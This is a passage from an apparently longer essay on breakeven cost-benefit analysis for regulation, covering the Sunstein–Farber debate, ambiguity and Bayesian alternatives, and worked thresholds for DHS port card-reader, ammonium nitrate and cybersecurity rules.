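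Farber is most concerned about tail risks, meaning outcomes that are unlikely but far worse than the expected one. Suppose the chemical plant official thinks the guards would cut the yearly chance of a release by 0.8 percentage points. If a release would do $2 billion of damage, the benefit is $16 million a year, which is less than the rule's $20 million cost. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the wind would carry the gas into a crowded district and raise the damage to $20 billion. The average damage is then 0.95 × $2 billion + 0.05 × $20 billion, or $2.9 billion. The benefit rises to about $23 million a year, which exceeds the cost. An official who asked only whether the benefit would probably exceed the cost would still reject the rule, because there is a 95 percent chance that a release would do only $2 billion of damage.

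This is a mistake in using the method, not in the arithmetic, because L in the formula is supposed to be the average loss. Farber argues that officials tend to leave out the tail before they do the arithmetic. Agencies did not anticipate that terrorists would fly planes into buildings, that a deep-water oil rig might have a massive blowout, or that a tsunami might cause a reactor meltdown. An upper bound based on what officials considered plausible would have excluded all three.

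### Comparison with values already assigned

When an agency has no direct bound, Sunstein suggests looking at values the government already uses. At the time of his article, the value of a statistical life was about $9 million, and the EPA valued a nonfatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000, chronic lung disease at $21,000 and an emergency visit for asthma at $430. An agency can place other injuries among these, and he argues that no injury short of death should be valued at more than $9 million.

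Dividing the cost by the number of people or things affected often makes the comparison possible. Sunstein imagines a clean water rule that costs $200 million and has no effect on human health. If the rule slightly improves 20 small lakes of no great beauty or recreational use, it costs $10 million per lake, more than the government would spend to save a life. If it greatly improves 200,000 lakes and rivers, some of them very large, it costs $1,000 per lake or river and becomes plausible to justify.

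The choice of unit can mislead, as Sunstein points out in discussing the Justice Department's 2010 rules on access to buildings for people with disabilities. The department could not put a dollar value on the benefit to wheelchair users of getting onto a toilet without help, so it calculated what each use would have to be worth for the benefits to equal the costs. For toilet rooms with doors that open outward, the costs exceeded the monetized benefits by $32.6 million a year. With 677 million uses a year, the threshold was just under 5 cents per use. Rooms with doors that open inward are fewer and cost more to alter. Their shortfall was $19.1 million a year for 8.7 million uses, or about $2.20 per use.

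Sunstein warns that such figures make almost any rule look cheap. An employee who uses the toilet twice a day on 300 working days makes 600 visits a year, which at $2 a visit comes to $1,200. On the same assumptions, the outward-opening doors come to $30 a year. A cent a day from every American would total more than $1 billion a year. An agency can avoid the problem by publishing the threshold both per use and per person per year.

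The department did at least calculate separate thresholds for the two kinds of room. A combined threshold of about 7.5 cents per use would have hidden that one of the two provisions needed $2.20 to break even. It is harder to say whether $2.20 is a reasonable price, because the department had no evidence of what independent access was worth to the people concerned. Sunstein considers the department's conclusion reasonable, but admits that the answer would not be self-evident in a hypothetical version where the gap is $1,000 a year per employee.

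Farber argues that comparisons like these often involve unlike things. The value of a statistical life measures how much extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs. The benefits of cleaner water may be a larger catch for a fishery or a clearer lake for residents and tourists, and even a modest improvement in a large body of water could be worth more than $9 million. Sunstein's article treats it as obvious that a sea otter's life is worth less than a human's. Farber agrees that most people think humans matter more, but notes that the $9 million does not measure how much humans matter. He thinks an otter would probably still be valued at less than that, though he would not be surprised if a blue whale were valued at more.

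He also shows that the same intuition can support the opposite conclusion when the question is worded differently. Most people might agree to give up the price of one cigarette, about 25 cents, to keep a gallon of some nasty pollutant out of a lake. Ten factories that each discharge 12,000 gallons a day would add 120,000 gallons, which at 25 cents a gallon comes to $30,000 a day, or almost $11 million a year. Anyone who would give up the cigarette has therefore agreed that protecting the lake is worth more than a statistical life.

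The two also disagree about whose valuation counts. For the toilet rules, the Justice Department also calculated what the average American would have to pay each year for other people's access, which came to between 2 and 7 cents for each of several requirements. Sunstein rejects this measure and would count only the people who benefit, and perhaps their friends and families. Farber argues that the country may have passed the law because the whole population values equal access as a matter of fairness, in which case studies of workers' pay give no idea of how large that value is. Sunstein accepts that payment is a poor guide to antidiscrimination rights, since the government would never offer wheelchair users access on condition that they paid for it. But he replies that the government spends a definite sum on access whatever it thinks about pricing dignity, and that officials should know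 what they are giving up for it.

Farber's objection is strongest when the two values come from different kinds of evidence, such as wages for one and scenery or fairness for the other. It has less force for injuries and illnesses, where both values can rest on what people would pay to reduce risks to their own health. Most of the loss in a gas release consists of deaths, so the chemical plant official can safely use the standard value for a life. But that value helps estimate only L. The official cannot use other prices to find the missing numbers, which were how likely an attack is and how many attacks guards would stop.

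### Conditional justification

When an agency has neither a bound nor a useful comparison, Sunstein recommends that it state what would have to be true for the benefits to justify the costs. One of his examples is the Food and Drug Administration's 2011 proposal to make restaurant chains print calorie counts on their menus. The agency said that it knew of no comprehensive data that would let it predict how customers would respond. It calculated instead that the rule would break even if at least 0.06 percent of obese adults ate 100 fewer calories a week.

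Agencies often publish thresholds in the same form while having quite different amounts of evidence that they will meet them.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Threshold | Reason to expect the rule to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hand-held phones for truck and bus drivers (2011) | $12.1 million | Two deaths prevented a year | Research on the danger of reaching for a phone and dialing |
| Safer loading of hazardous materials (proposed 2011) | $3.5 million | 40 percent fewer incidents at affected firms | Published research and expert judgment |
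| Calorie counts on menus (proposed 2011) | $35 million to $130 million | 0.06 percent of obese adults eat 100 fewer calories a week | No prediction |
| Prison rape standards (2012) | $468.5 million | 1,671 fewer victims a year | Not explained |

The loading rule had by far the most demanding threshold, but the case for it was stronger than the case for the menu rule because the agency could give a reason to believe the 40 percent figure. A critic could test whether the menu rule meets its low threshold by looking for cities that already required calorie counts and checking whether people there ate less.

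Sunstein values conditional justifications mainly for this openness. They make clear what information is missing, and officials can test the assumptions once the rule has been in force for a while. He does not claim that they settle whether to adopt the rule. He writes that an agency that goes ahead without knowing whether its assumptions hold is opting for precaution, relying on a hunch or just stating its conclusion. His example is a rule meant to make a financial crisis slightly less likely, by an amount that nobody can specify.

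Critics might say that officials in such a case could just as well flip a coin. Sunstein considers this a strong objection. He admits that in rare cases the best officials can do may be to "pick", a term from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. To pick is to take one option without a reason to prefer it, as a shopper takes one of several identical cans from a shelf. He also allows that officials might have to "opt", Ullmann-Margalit's word for making a decision so large that it changes the values by which the person would have judged it. An agency that picks has to explain why it acted as it did, because the law ordinarily forbids arbitrary decisions.

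Sunstein rejects the general rule that an agency in this position should leave people alone until it can prove its case. He thinks a presumption against acting is also arbitrary if the benefits could be very large, and that it is not irrational to buy insurance without knowing the odds of a loss. This is reasonable, but it does not help an official decide how much insurance to buy. An official who used it to justify one rule could use it equally well to justify another that costs ten times as much.

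### Whether the threshold decides

Under the 2003 Circular A-4, an agency should use "professional judgment" to decide how much a rule's important effects matter when it cannot monetize them. The threshold helps officials evaluate the significance of these effects, and the agency should also say which are most important and why. Farber reads the circular as treating the threshold as one aid among others. He thinks Sunstein makes it the controlling test in nearly every case where numbers are missing.

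Farber's reading is fair for part of Sunstein's framework. When an agency can put bounds on a benefit, Sunstein tells it to add them to the other benefits and, within legal limits, to go ahead if the total justifies the costs and stop if it does not. When the agency has only a conditional justification, he gives no such instruction. His position on disasters that have never happened, which are the hardest cases, is therefore closer to the circular's than Farber acknowledges.

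Farber also complains that Sunstein offers no evidence that breakeven analysis improves decisions. Sunstein's article cites no experiments comparing breakeven analysis with other methods, and no later studies of whether rules justified in this way delivered the benefits they needed to break even. The agency rules that Sunstein collected cannot supply this evidence. They are all rules that agencies had proposed, adopted or placed on their agendas, so they do not show how often a threshold persuaded an agency to drop an idea.

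### Farber's alternatives

Farber proposes alternatives to breakeven analysis, some more technical and some less. For missing values, he would consider surveys that ask a representative sample what they would pay. Critics say the answers express a wish to seem generous, since people often name the same sum however large the problem is. Farber replies that an official who estimates the value of a sea otter by intuition is also relying on a survey, but of only one person. Sunstein's doubts about the $310,000 figure for prison rape apply to such surveys.

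When an agency lacks a probability, it can use expert elicitation, which means systematically asking a range of outside specialists for their estimates. This guards against the agency's staff just agreeing with one another. The 2003 circular recommends it for some rules. It should work well when the experts have relevant experience, as engineers do with valves that occasionally fail. But experts estimating the probability of an attack that has never happened may all be relying on the same few facts.

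Another option is a safe minimum standard, which rules out any course known to be dangerous without weighing its costs and benefits. A related rule requires officials to keep the probability of a specified disaster below a fixed level. The chemical plant official might decide, for example, that the yearly chance of a release must not exceed 1 percent, whatever the cost. Somebody still has to choose that level, and the official has to know whether the guards achieve it. Farber cites work by two economists showing that a safe minimum standard is the best policy if managers can put lower bounds on how serious the catastrophe is and on how the risk changes with conditions. His doubts about whether officials can set such bounds therefore apply here too.

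He gives most space to ambiguity models, which economists designed for decision-makers who have several theories of a risk and do not know which is right. The simpler kind is the α-maxmin model. The decision-maker works out the expected result of each option under every theory, takes the worst and the best, and combines them:

V = α × worst + (1 − α) × best

Here α is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the worst case deserves. Suppose one group of advisers tells the chemical plant official that the yearly chance of a release is 0.5 percent and another says 5 percent, but both agree that the guards would stop half of releases. The table shows the expected yearly cost to society, including the $20 million for guards.

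| | Chance of a release is 0.5 percent | Chance of a release is 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| No guards | $10 million | $100 million |
| Guards | $25 million | $70 million |

The combined cost in millions of dollars is 10 + 90α without guards and 25 + 45α with them, so the guards are worth buying when α is greater than one-third. If both groups had put the chance above 2 percent, the guards would have been worth buying at any α, and an ordinary breakeven calculation would have given the same answer. The model adds to that calculation only when the rule passes under one theory and fails under another.

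A more general model, by the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, separates how likely each theory is from how much the decision-maker dislikes not knowing which one is true:

V = μ₁ × φ(U₁) + μ₂ × φ(U₂)

U₁ and U₂ are an option's expected results under the two theories, μ₁ and μ₂ are the probabilities the decision-maker assigns to them, and φ is a function that gives bad results more weight the more the decision-maker dislikes ambiguity. An official who did not mind ambiguity would buy the guards if the 5 percent theory had more than a one-third chance of being right. An official who disliked ambiguity would buy them at a somewhat lower probability, because the guards narrow the gap between the expected results under the two theories.

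When the evidence points both ways, these models require an official to state how much weight the alarming theory should have, which breakeven analysis leaves unstated. They do not supply the weight. Farber notes that interest groups would have an incentive to exaggerate the scenarios. In the example, if the alarmed advisers said 10 percent instead of 5, the official would need an α of only about 0.16 to favor the guards.

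Farber's less technical suggestion is to describe the uncertainty fully in words and let readers judge. He points to American securities law, under which companies disclose uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect their finances, and to environmental rules that at the time required agencies to discuss unlikely catastrophic effects if credible science supported them. Neither system requires a threshold. An agency could also write out several detailed scenarios, which may push planners to imagine events they would otherwise dismiss. Describing the uncertainty this way addresses neglected extreme outcomes better than a threshold alone does. But a vivid scenario can frighten people into paying for a precaution that does almost nothing, and a threshold would have shown them the problem.

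Finally, Farber would let Congress and elected officials decide what to do when the numbers can't settle the question. The 2003 law behind the prison standards set a goal of "zero-tolerance" for prison rape, and he takes this as a reason to resolve doubts in favor of protection. But the law also limited how much the standards could add to prison costs, so it does not fully answer how strict they should be. He thinks a breakeven threshold can make a political choice look like a technical one. An agency can reduce that danger by publishing the threshold and stating that the official who signs the rule is responsible for the remaining judgment.

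### Estimating the benefit anyway

Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, take the opposite approach in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016). They want agencies to estimate the benefits they now leave unquantified, even if the first estimate is little more than an informed guess. Under their Bayesian method, officials begin with their best current estimate, called a prior, and use the rules of probability to revise it as evidence arrives.

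In the chemical plant example, suppose the official thinks the 0.5 percent and 5 percent theories are equally likely. The average yearly chance of a release is then 2.75 percent. Guards who stop half of releases would save an average of $27.5 million a year and cost $20 million, so the rule passes. Suppose the government postpones it anyway and ten years pass without a release. The chance of that is 95 percent if the 0.5 percent theory is true and 60 percent if the 5 percent theory is true. The probability of the 5 percent theory therefore falls from 50 percent to about 39 percent, and the average yearly chance of a release falls to about 2.2 percent. The guards would still save $22.4 million a year. After twenty years without a release, the saving would be about $17.8 million a year, and the rule would no longer pass.

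This calculation treats years without an accident as evidence of safety, but not proof. An agency that took ten such years as proof, as Farber fears, would drop the rule too soon, and one that ignored them would keep it forever. But the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If an official had given the 5 percent theory a one-third chance, the rule would have only just broken even at the start, and a few years without an accident would have put it below breakeven.

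Breakeven analysis let the Justice Department adopt its prison standards without saying how many assaults it expected them to prevent. Masur and Posner's approach would have required it to publish an estimate, which later officials could have compared with the records of prisons that adopted the standards. The department could also have estimated the effect of the stricter standards that commenters wanted and compared the net benefits of the two versions.

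The objection is that a guess can gain authority once it appears in an official document. Sunstein reports that some scholars of financial regulation worry that regulators who compare costs with benefits in such cases are pretending to have information they lack, and he thinks these scholars may sometimes be right. The biases Farber lists also apply to a prior at least as much as to a bound. An agency could limit the damage by publishing its estimate and the threshold together. Readers who distrusted the estimate could then see how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.

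## Breakeven estimates for terrorism and cyberattack rules

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) often faces the chemical plant official's problem. Congress has ordered the department to write rules against terrorist attacks. Its agencies can estimate the cost of the equipment and paperwork those rules require and model the damage an attack would do, but they cannot say how many attacks a rule would prevent. For two rules, one on identity cards at ports and one on a fertilizer that bombers have used as an explosive, the agencies instead calculated how often each rule would have to prevent an attack to repay its cost.

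### Card readers at ports

Since 2009, anyone who enters a secure area of a US port without an escort has needed a Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC), a card that the Transportation Security Administration issues after a background check. A guard normally looks at the card's hologram and expiry date and compares the photograph with the holder's face. Someone who resembles the owner of a stolen card may get past this check, and a revoked card looks the same as a valid one. The Coast Guard's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC)—Reader Requirements* (2013) proposed electronic readers that match the holder's fingerprint to one stored on the card and check the card against a list of canceled cards.

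Congress had already required readers in a 2006 law, so the Coast Guard mainly had to decide which sites needed them. It chose 532 port facilities and 38 vessels, mostly because they handle very dangerous bulk cargoes or serve ships certified for more than 1,000 passengers. These were less than 5 percent of the facilities and vessels under its port security rules but, by its estimate, accounted for about 80 percent of the potential harm. Industry would pay about $65 million in the first year, $68 million in the second and roughly $7 million in most later years. The annualized cost is $26.5 million at a 7 percent discount rate.

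To estimate the loss from an attack, the Coast Guard considered three kinds that better access control might interrupt: a truck bomb, an assault by an armed team, and a bomb carried in by someone who appears to have legitimate business there. It used its risk model to estimate the deaths and serious injuries from each attack at each target, then took the worst of the three at each target and averaged these losses. It valued a statistical life at $6.3 million. The average was $3,468.7 million, equivalent to about 550 deaths. Dividing the average loss by the rule's yearly cost gives the threshold of one averted attack every 130.9 years.

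The Coast Guard also stated the threshold as a 0.8 percent "required reduction in risk", and concluded that such small changes suggested the benefits justified the costs. This is an absolute reduction, so the readers have to lower the yearly chance of a successful attack somewhere among the covered sites by about 0.8 percentage points. If terrorists would otherwise succeed once every 50 years, the readers must stop 38 percent of those attacks for the rule to break even. At once a century, they must stop 76 percent, and at once every 200 years the rule cannot break even.

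### Sales of ammonium nitrate

Ammonium nitrate is a fertilizer and an ingredient of commercial explosives. It was also the main explosive in the 1995 bombing of the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City, according to the *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* page of CISA, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agency that now runs the program. In 2007 Congress told DHS to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. The department's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011) proposed that buyers and sellers register so that DHS could check their names against the government's Terrorist Screening Database. Sellers would verify the buyer's identity and registration at each sale, keep records for two years and report thefts within a day.

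The rule would have covered between 65,000 and 106,000 farms and businesses. DHS estimated that it would cost between $43 million and $148 million a year, with a mean of $95.5 million. Checks at the point of sale made up more than half of the cost. DHS based its estimate of the loss from an attack on the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. At $6 million per statistical life, the deaths come to about $1 billion. Other direct costs, such as replacing the building, raised the total to $1.35 billion. At the mean cost, the program would break even if it averted one such bombing every 14.1 years.

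This is a much harder test than the one for port readers. The bombing happened 16 years before the proposal. If terrorists would otherwise carry out one such attack every 16 years, the expected yearly loss is about $84 million, and the program would not break even at its mean cost even if it stopped every attack. At the lowest cost estimate, it would have to stop about half. One event is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, and starting the count in the year of the bombing probably makes them look more common than they are. An official who thought the danger had grown since 1995 could defend a higher baseline, but would have to say how much higher.

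### How the loss estimate sets the answer

The thresholds move in proportion to the loss, which depends heavily on the value of a statistical life and the attack the analyst imagines. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, supposing that the Coast Guard's figure for injuries rises with its figure for deaths.

| Assumption | Port readers: one averted attack every | Ammonium nitrate: one averted attack every |
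|---|---|---|
| As published | 131 years | 14 years |
| Value of a statistical life is $10 million | 208 years | 21 years |
| Discount rate is 3 percent instead of 7 | 140 years | 14 years |
| Attack does a tenth of the damage | 13 years | 1.4 years |

The discount rate has a small effect on the port rule, because ports buy most of the readers at the start, and almost none on the fertilizer rule, whose costs seem to be spread fairly evenly over time. Updating the value of a statistical life makes both rules look about 50% better.

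The Coast Guard's final port rule, *Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC)—Reader Requirements* (2016), shows the same effect. Its threshold was one averted attack every 234.3 years. The Coast Guard had cut the rule's cost by dropping some sites and using lower equipment prices, but at the old loss estimate those cuts would have moved the threshold only to between 154 and 158 years. The rest of the change implies that the average loss had risen to more than $5 billion. Most of that rise probably came from a higher value of a statistical life. Raising it from $6.3 million to between $9 million and $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies were using by then, would increase the loss by about the right amount.

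The Coast Guard now wrote that the small changes in risk "strongly suggest" that the benefits justify the costs. But it had no better evidence that the card readers would stop attackers, and its estimate was too uncertain to report to one decimal place. The same document gives the annualized cost as both $22.5 million and $21.9 million, a difference that alone moves the threshold by about six years.

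The assumed attack affects the breakeven estimate more than the value assigned to a life does. The Coast Guard took the loss from the worst of three attacks at each site and averaged across sites. Real attackers sometimes choose badly or build bombs that fail to explode properly, so the average loss from actual attacks is probably lower. For ammonium nitrate, DHS used one historical attack, which was unusually deadly. A program that prevented a mixture of large and small bombings would have to prevent more of them to break even.

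An analyst could correct for this by giving each size of attack its own probability. Suppose one ammonium nitrate bombing in five would be as bad as Oklahoma City and the rest would do $100 million of damage each. The average loss would be 0.2 × $1.35 billion + 0.8 × $100 million, or $350 million, and the program would have to avert one bombing every 3.7 years to break even. An analyst worried about extreme attacks could instead add a small chance of one far worse than Oklahoma City, which would reduce the number of bombings the program had to avert. Either analyst would have to publish the probabilities, and critics could then dispute them.

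### Wider versions of the port rule

The Coast Guard also calculated thresholds for several wider versions of its proposal, which would have added container terminals; petroleum refineries, petroleum storage and other sites that handle hazardous materials in bulk; or the whole of the next risk group. It rejected all of these, and their thresholds were worse than the proposal's. Even so, the thresholds make the wider versions look much better than they are. Each one divides the average loss across all covered sites by the total cost, so the original high-risk sites make up for the weaker results of the added ones.

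In the published figures, the 532 facilities covered by the proposal have an average loss of $3,468.7 million per attack. Adding 119 container terminals lowers the average to $2,878.9 million. If the Coast Guard weighted every facility equally, these averages imply that an attack on an average container terminal would do only about $242 million of harm. Card readers at the terminals would add $62.5 million a year to the cost, so to break even they would have to avert roughly one attack on a container terminal every 3.9 years.

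| Version | Yearly cost | Threshold for the whole rule | Threshold for the added sites alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | $26.5 million | 130.9 years | |
| With container terminals | $89.0 million | 32.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With petroleum and other bulk hazardous sites | $59.7 million | 29.8 years | 11.3 years |
| With the next risk group | $141.2 million | 8.1 years | 3.4 years |

The Coast Guard was right to leave out container terminals. A threshold of 32 years might persuade an official to include them, but one attack every four years at those terminals alone would be very hard to believe. The Coast Guard excluded them on other grounds, noting that the main danger at a container terminal is something hidden in a container, which a card reader cannot detect.

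The Coast Guard used a similar argument against extending the rule to another 100 vessels. The extension would have cost only $1.7 million more a year, so at the average loss the added readers would have had to avert about one attack every 2,000 years to break even. The Coast Guard refused despite this low threshold, because these vessels have crews of 14 or fewer who all know one another, so checking their identities with a reader would add almost nothing to security.

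### Whether the rule would stop the attack

Each threshold counts an attack as averted only if the rule prevents all of its damage. If port readers stopped one attack in four, terrorists would have to succeed about once every 33 years without the rule for it to break even. If the readers stopped one in ten, terrorists would have to succeed about once every 13 years. The Coast Guard wrote that the data needed to estimate the reduction in risk were not available, so it had no estimate to compare with these figures.

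The attack scenarios give reason for doubt. In the truck bomb scenario, the terrorists try to overcome any guards and barriers. A fingerprint reader does little against a driver who is willing to crash through the gate. When a commenter raised the danger that approaching vehicles pose to guards, the Coast Guard replied that attempts to breach the perimeter by force were outside the scope of the rule. The readers are best suited to the third scenario, in which the bomber relies on looking legitimate. But the loss estimate uses the worst attack at each site, which may often be one the readers would not stop. If they stopped only bombs carried by a person, and such a bomb did $500 million of harm on average, the threshold would fall from 131 years to about 19.

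The Coast Guard acknowledged that the card readers would not catch an impostor who had obtained a valid card with false documents. The fertilizer program has a similar weakness, since its database check stops only people who are already listed. The breakeven calculation should therefore count a repeat of the Oklahoma City bombing only if the bombers would be in the database, would give up for fear of being identified, or would make a seller suspicious.

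Some sites had also already taken precautions. The operator of one large West Coast passenger terminal told the Coast Guard that it had "superior security infrastructure" and that readers would add little. The Coast Guard responded by letting such operators add fingerprint checks to their existing systems, which lowers the cost, although its estimate still assumed that every site would buy readers. That assumption overstates the cost, but the rule would also reduce risk less at a terminal that already had good security.

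### Attackers who switch targets

A rule that protects one site may move an attack to another site instead of preventing it. The Coast Guard assumed that terrorists would find the highest-consequence targets most attractive, and used this assumption to justify protecting those sites first. But the assumption also implies that attackers choose among targets, so they could choose a different one if their first choice is protected.

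On the Coast Guard's figures, the rule could still be justified even if the readers only diverted attackers to other sites. By the method used for container terminals, an attack on an average site in the next risk group would do about $390 million of harm, which is about $3.1 billion less than an attack on a high-risk port. If every diverted attacker chose such a site, the readers would have to divert one every 116 years for the rule to break even, which is close to the published threshold.

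The result is very different if terrorists attack somewhere other than a port. Someone who wants to kill several hundred people can find crowds in many places that have no card readers. If half of the attackers the readers turned away did equal damage elsewhere, the readers would have to turn one away every 65 years for the rule to break even. If all of them did, the rule would have no benefit. An analyst therefore needs to consider what attackers want, because someone who wants to release a gas stored at one particular port has few other targets.

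Under the ammonium nitrate rule, bombers are more likely to switch materials. They might make another explosive, or steal the fertilizer instead of buying it. The rule's benefit would then be the difference in damage between the bomb they wanted to build and the one they built. The requirement to report thefts within a day addresses part of this problem. But several commenters told DHS that the rule would lead some buyers to use other fertilizers, and if farmers can change products to avoid paperwork, bombers can presumably look for alternatives too.

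The two rules also overlap, because the port calculation includes truck bombs, which terrorists could make from ammonium nitrate. If the sales program stops a bomber from buying the material, the port readers cannot stop the same bomber at the gate, so adding the two rules' benefits would count that attack twice. Commenters warned the Coast Guard about the combined cost of several agencies' security rules, and it replied that it had narrowed its own rule. That lowers the total cost but doesn't show whether the benefits of all the rules together could cover it.

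### Losses and costs left out

The Coast Guard counted only deaths and injuries, leaving out property damage, environmental damage and wider economic effects. One commenter objected that it had ignored the secondary cost of disrupting a port. The Coast Guard agreed and replied, correctly, that counting such effects would only increase the benefits of avoiding an attack. If the omitted losses were as large as the counted ones, the 2013 breakeven interval would double to one attack every 262 years.

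Those losses are hard to estimate because when an attack closes a port, some ships unload elsewhere, and neighboring ports gain part of what the first port loses. A national analysis should count the extra shipping costs, the delays and the goods that never arrive, but not the revenue that moved from one port to another. DHS avoided most of this difficulty in the fertilizer rule by counting only costs directly tied to the bombing. The two thresholds therefore use different definitions of a loss, and comparing them requires adjusting for the difference.

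Omitted costs would lower the threshold instead. In the pilot program that tested the readers, 17.1 percent of card reads failed, and workers whose cards fail have to wait for another check. The Coast Guard considered delays of 6 seconds to 2 minutes and one to five reads a week for each worker. Its estimates of the yearly cost of these delays ranged from about $90,000 to $9.1 million, and it used the average of $2.1 million. With the highest figure, the threshold would fall from 131 years to about 103. This change is much smaller than the effect of assuming that the readers would stop a tenth of attacks instead of all of them.

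### Auditors and the agency's reply

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published a report on the pilot in May 2013, two months after the proposal. In the report's title, GAO called the results unreliable and said the security benefits needed to be reassessed. Commenters used the report to argue that the rule should not go ahead. They cited its criticisms, including the poor design of the evaluation, missing data, and DHS's failure to show how the cards made ports safer.

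In its final rule, the Coast Guard said it "fundamentally disagrees" with the criticism of the pilot's data. It admitted problems with the pilot, which it blamed on immature technology, voluntary participation and incomplete cooperation at some sites. But it said the data were good enough to support the main findings, and that it had supplemented the data with published equipment prices and ports' security plans.

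This is a reasonable defense of the cost estimate. The pilot could measure how long a card takes to read, how often a read fails and what installation costs, but not how often a reader would stop a terrorist. GAO's doubt about the security benefits therefore concerned the number that the breakeven calculation had not estimated, and better cost data could not resolve it. The Coast Guard would have needed a different test, such as sending people with forged or borrowed cards to ports with and without readers and comparing how many got in. That test would measure only how well readers catch impostors, but it would give officials a figure to compare with the breakeven threshold.

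Some commenters thought the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. The Coast Guard replied that they had overlooked the value to the country of avoiding an attack, that owners left to themselves tend to spend too little on security, and that Congress had ordered the rule. The point about owners is a good reason for government to act, since much of the harm from an attack would fall on other people, but it is not evidence that this particular precaution works.

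### What became of the two rules

The port rule was due to take effect on 23 August 2018. Three weeks earlier, a new law barred its implementation, according to the official agenda entry quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CG Final Rule on 2nd Delay* (2024). In 2020 the Coast Guard delayed the requirement for three years at facilities handling dangerous cargoes, but let it take effect for large passenger terminals and one large passenger vessel, as HSToday reported. Congress then moved the earliest date for the delayed facilities to May 2026. The Coast Guard's *TWIC—Reader Requirements; Second Delay of Effective Date* (2024) announced a further delay for certain facilities, until 8 May 2029 according to the agency's *Federal Register Notice* (2024).

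The research organization RAND has meanwhile produced a study with a risk model for the facilities and a cost-benefit analysis of the rule. The Coast Guard published the study for the industry and said it was reviewing it to decide whether to change the 2016 rule. Agencies usually do a full analysis before issuing a rule, but they should order one afterward if the original case rested on a breakeven threshold and the missing number may now be possible to estimate.

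DHS has never finalized the ammonium nitrate rule, although a 2007 law required it to regulate sales of the chemical. It held public meetings on the proposal in 2011. CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations* records that the agency released a redacted technical report by Sandia National Laboratories in 2019 and invited comments on it. The Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) still lists the program under "long-term actions", the category for rules on which an agency expects to take no action within a year.

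### Cyberattacks

DHS agencies also write rules against cyberattacks. The same Federal Register list includes a completed Coast Guard rule on cybersecurity in marine transportation. An analyst can calculate the years per averted attack for such a rule, but would first have to change the Coast Guard's method for card readers. An attack that shuts down a port's computers for a week may not kill or injure anyone, so if the analyst counted only deaths and injuries, the loss would be zero and no number of averted attacks would repay the cost.

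Most of the loss would come from disruption, so the breakeven estimate could depend heavily on how an analyst treats diverted business. Suppose that an attack costs a terminal $100 million in revenue, of which $70 million goes to neighboring terminals, and that a security rule costs $10 million a year. If the analyst counts all the lost revenue, the rule breaks even by averting one attack every ten years. Counting only the $30 million that no terminal recovers raises the threshold to one every three years, not counting any cost of delay.

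Cyberattacks are easier to analyze in one respect, because small ones happen often enough for officials to count them and observe whether a precaution reduces them. Officials can then subtract that benefit from the rule's cost and calculate a threshold only for the rare, severe attack. Suppose a rule costs $20 million a year and firms suffer 50 ordinary attacks a year at an average of $1 million each. If records show that the rule stops a fifth of them, it saves $10 million a year. To cover the other $10 million, the rule would have to avert one severe attack that would do $5 billion of damage every 500 years. Without the records, the threshold would have been one every 250 years. The analyst should not assume that the rule also stops a fifth of severe attacks, because the people behind them may be far more skilled.

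Rules that require firms to report attacks provide their benefit by warning others, so their breakeven estimates need a different unit. If a reporting rule costs $30 million a year, and one report in ten saves another firm $5 million, firms must file 60 reports a year, six of them useful, for the rule to break even. An agency could check this within a few years by tracking what happens to the reports, including how quickly it passes on the warnings and whether other firms act on them.

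Attackers can also switch targets more easily online than at a port. An attacker blocked by one company's defenses can try thousands of others from the same computer, so protecting one industry may send attacks to another. If a rule instead leads a software maker to fix a flaw that all its customers share, the rule also protects firms it does not cover, and a breakeven threshold calculated for the regulated industry alone will be too high.

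## Losses with no agreed upper limit

For port security and fertilizer sales, officials could take the loss from a casualty model or a past bombing. Critics could dispute the figure, but nobody claimed it was hundreds of times too small. Estimates of the loss from a financial crisis differ by a factor of more than 300, and some writers on human extinction treat the loss as so large that it outweighs any cost to people now alive. With losses like these, breakeven analysis can seem to justify almost any rule, because any reduction in the probability of an enormous loss, however small, appears to be worth almost any cost.

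The absolute threshold, C / L, shrinks toward zero as the loss L grows, so for any given fall in probability, some loss is large enough to justify the cost C. But knowing only that the fall is more than zero doesn't tell us how large it is. A rule that lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a billion is worth $1,000 a year. Unless the loss is infinite, someone still has to estimate the fall and compare it with the threshold.

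If the loss were infinite, the calculation could not help an official choose between rules. Any rule that lowered the risk would have an infinite expected benefit, whether it cost $1 million or $1 trillion, and so would any stricter version that lowered the risk a little further. The official would also have to reject any rule that might raise the risk, however slightly, because its expected harm would be infinite too.

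### The financial crisis case

In a 2014 draft of *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein tests the limits of breakeven analysis using the risk of another financial crisis. He supposes that a rule costs between $300 million and $5 billion and that a crisis would cost at least $150 billion. Some analysts put the top of the range at $3 trillion and others at $51 trillion. Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl calculated the figures up to $3 trillion by taking 1 to 20 percent of yearly US output, and would themselves use $1 trillion to $2 trillion. The $51 trillion figure is more than three times yearly US output, so it must cover losses spread over many years.

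The table shows what the rule has to achieve at each loss. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that, without the rule, a crisis happens about once in 50 years.

| Loss from a crisis | Fall in yearly chance needed by a $5 billion rule | Fall needed by a $2 billion rule | Share of crises the $5 billion rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 3.3 points | 1.3 points | 167 percent |
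| $1 trillion | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 25 percent |
| $3 trillion | 0.17 points | 0.07 points | 8 percent |
| $51 trillion | 0.01 points | 0.004 points | 0.5 percent |

At the lowest loss in the table, the $5 billion rule would cost more than it saved even if it ended financial crises altogether. The same rule would break even at the highest loss if it prevented one crisis in 200.

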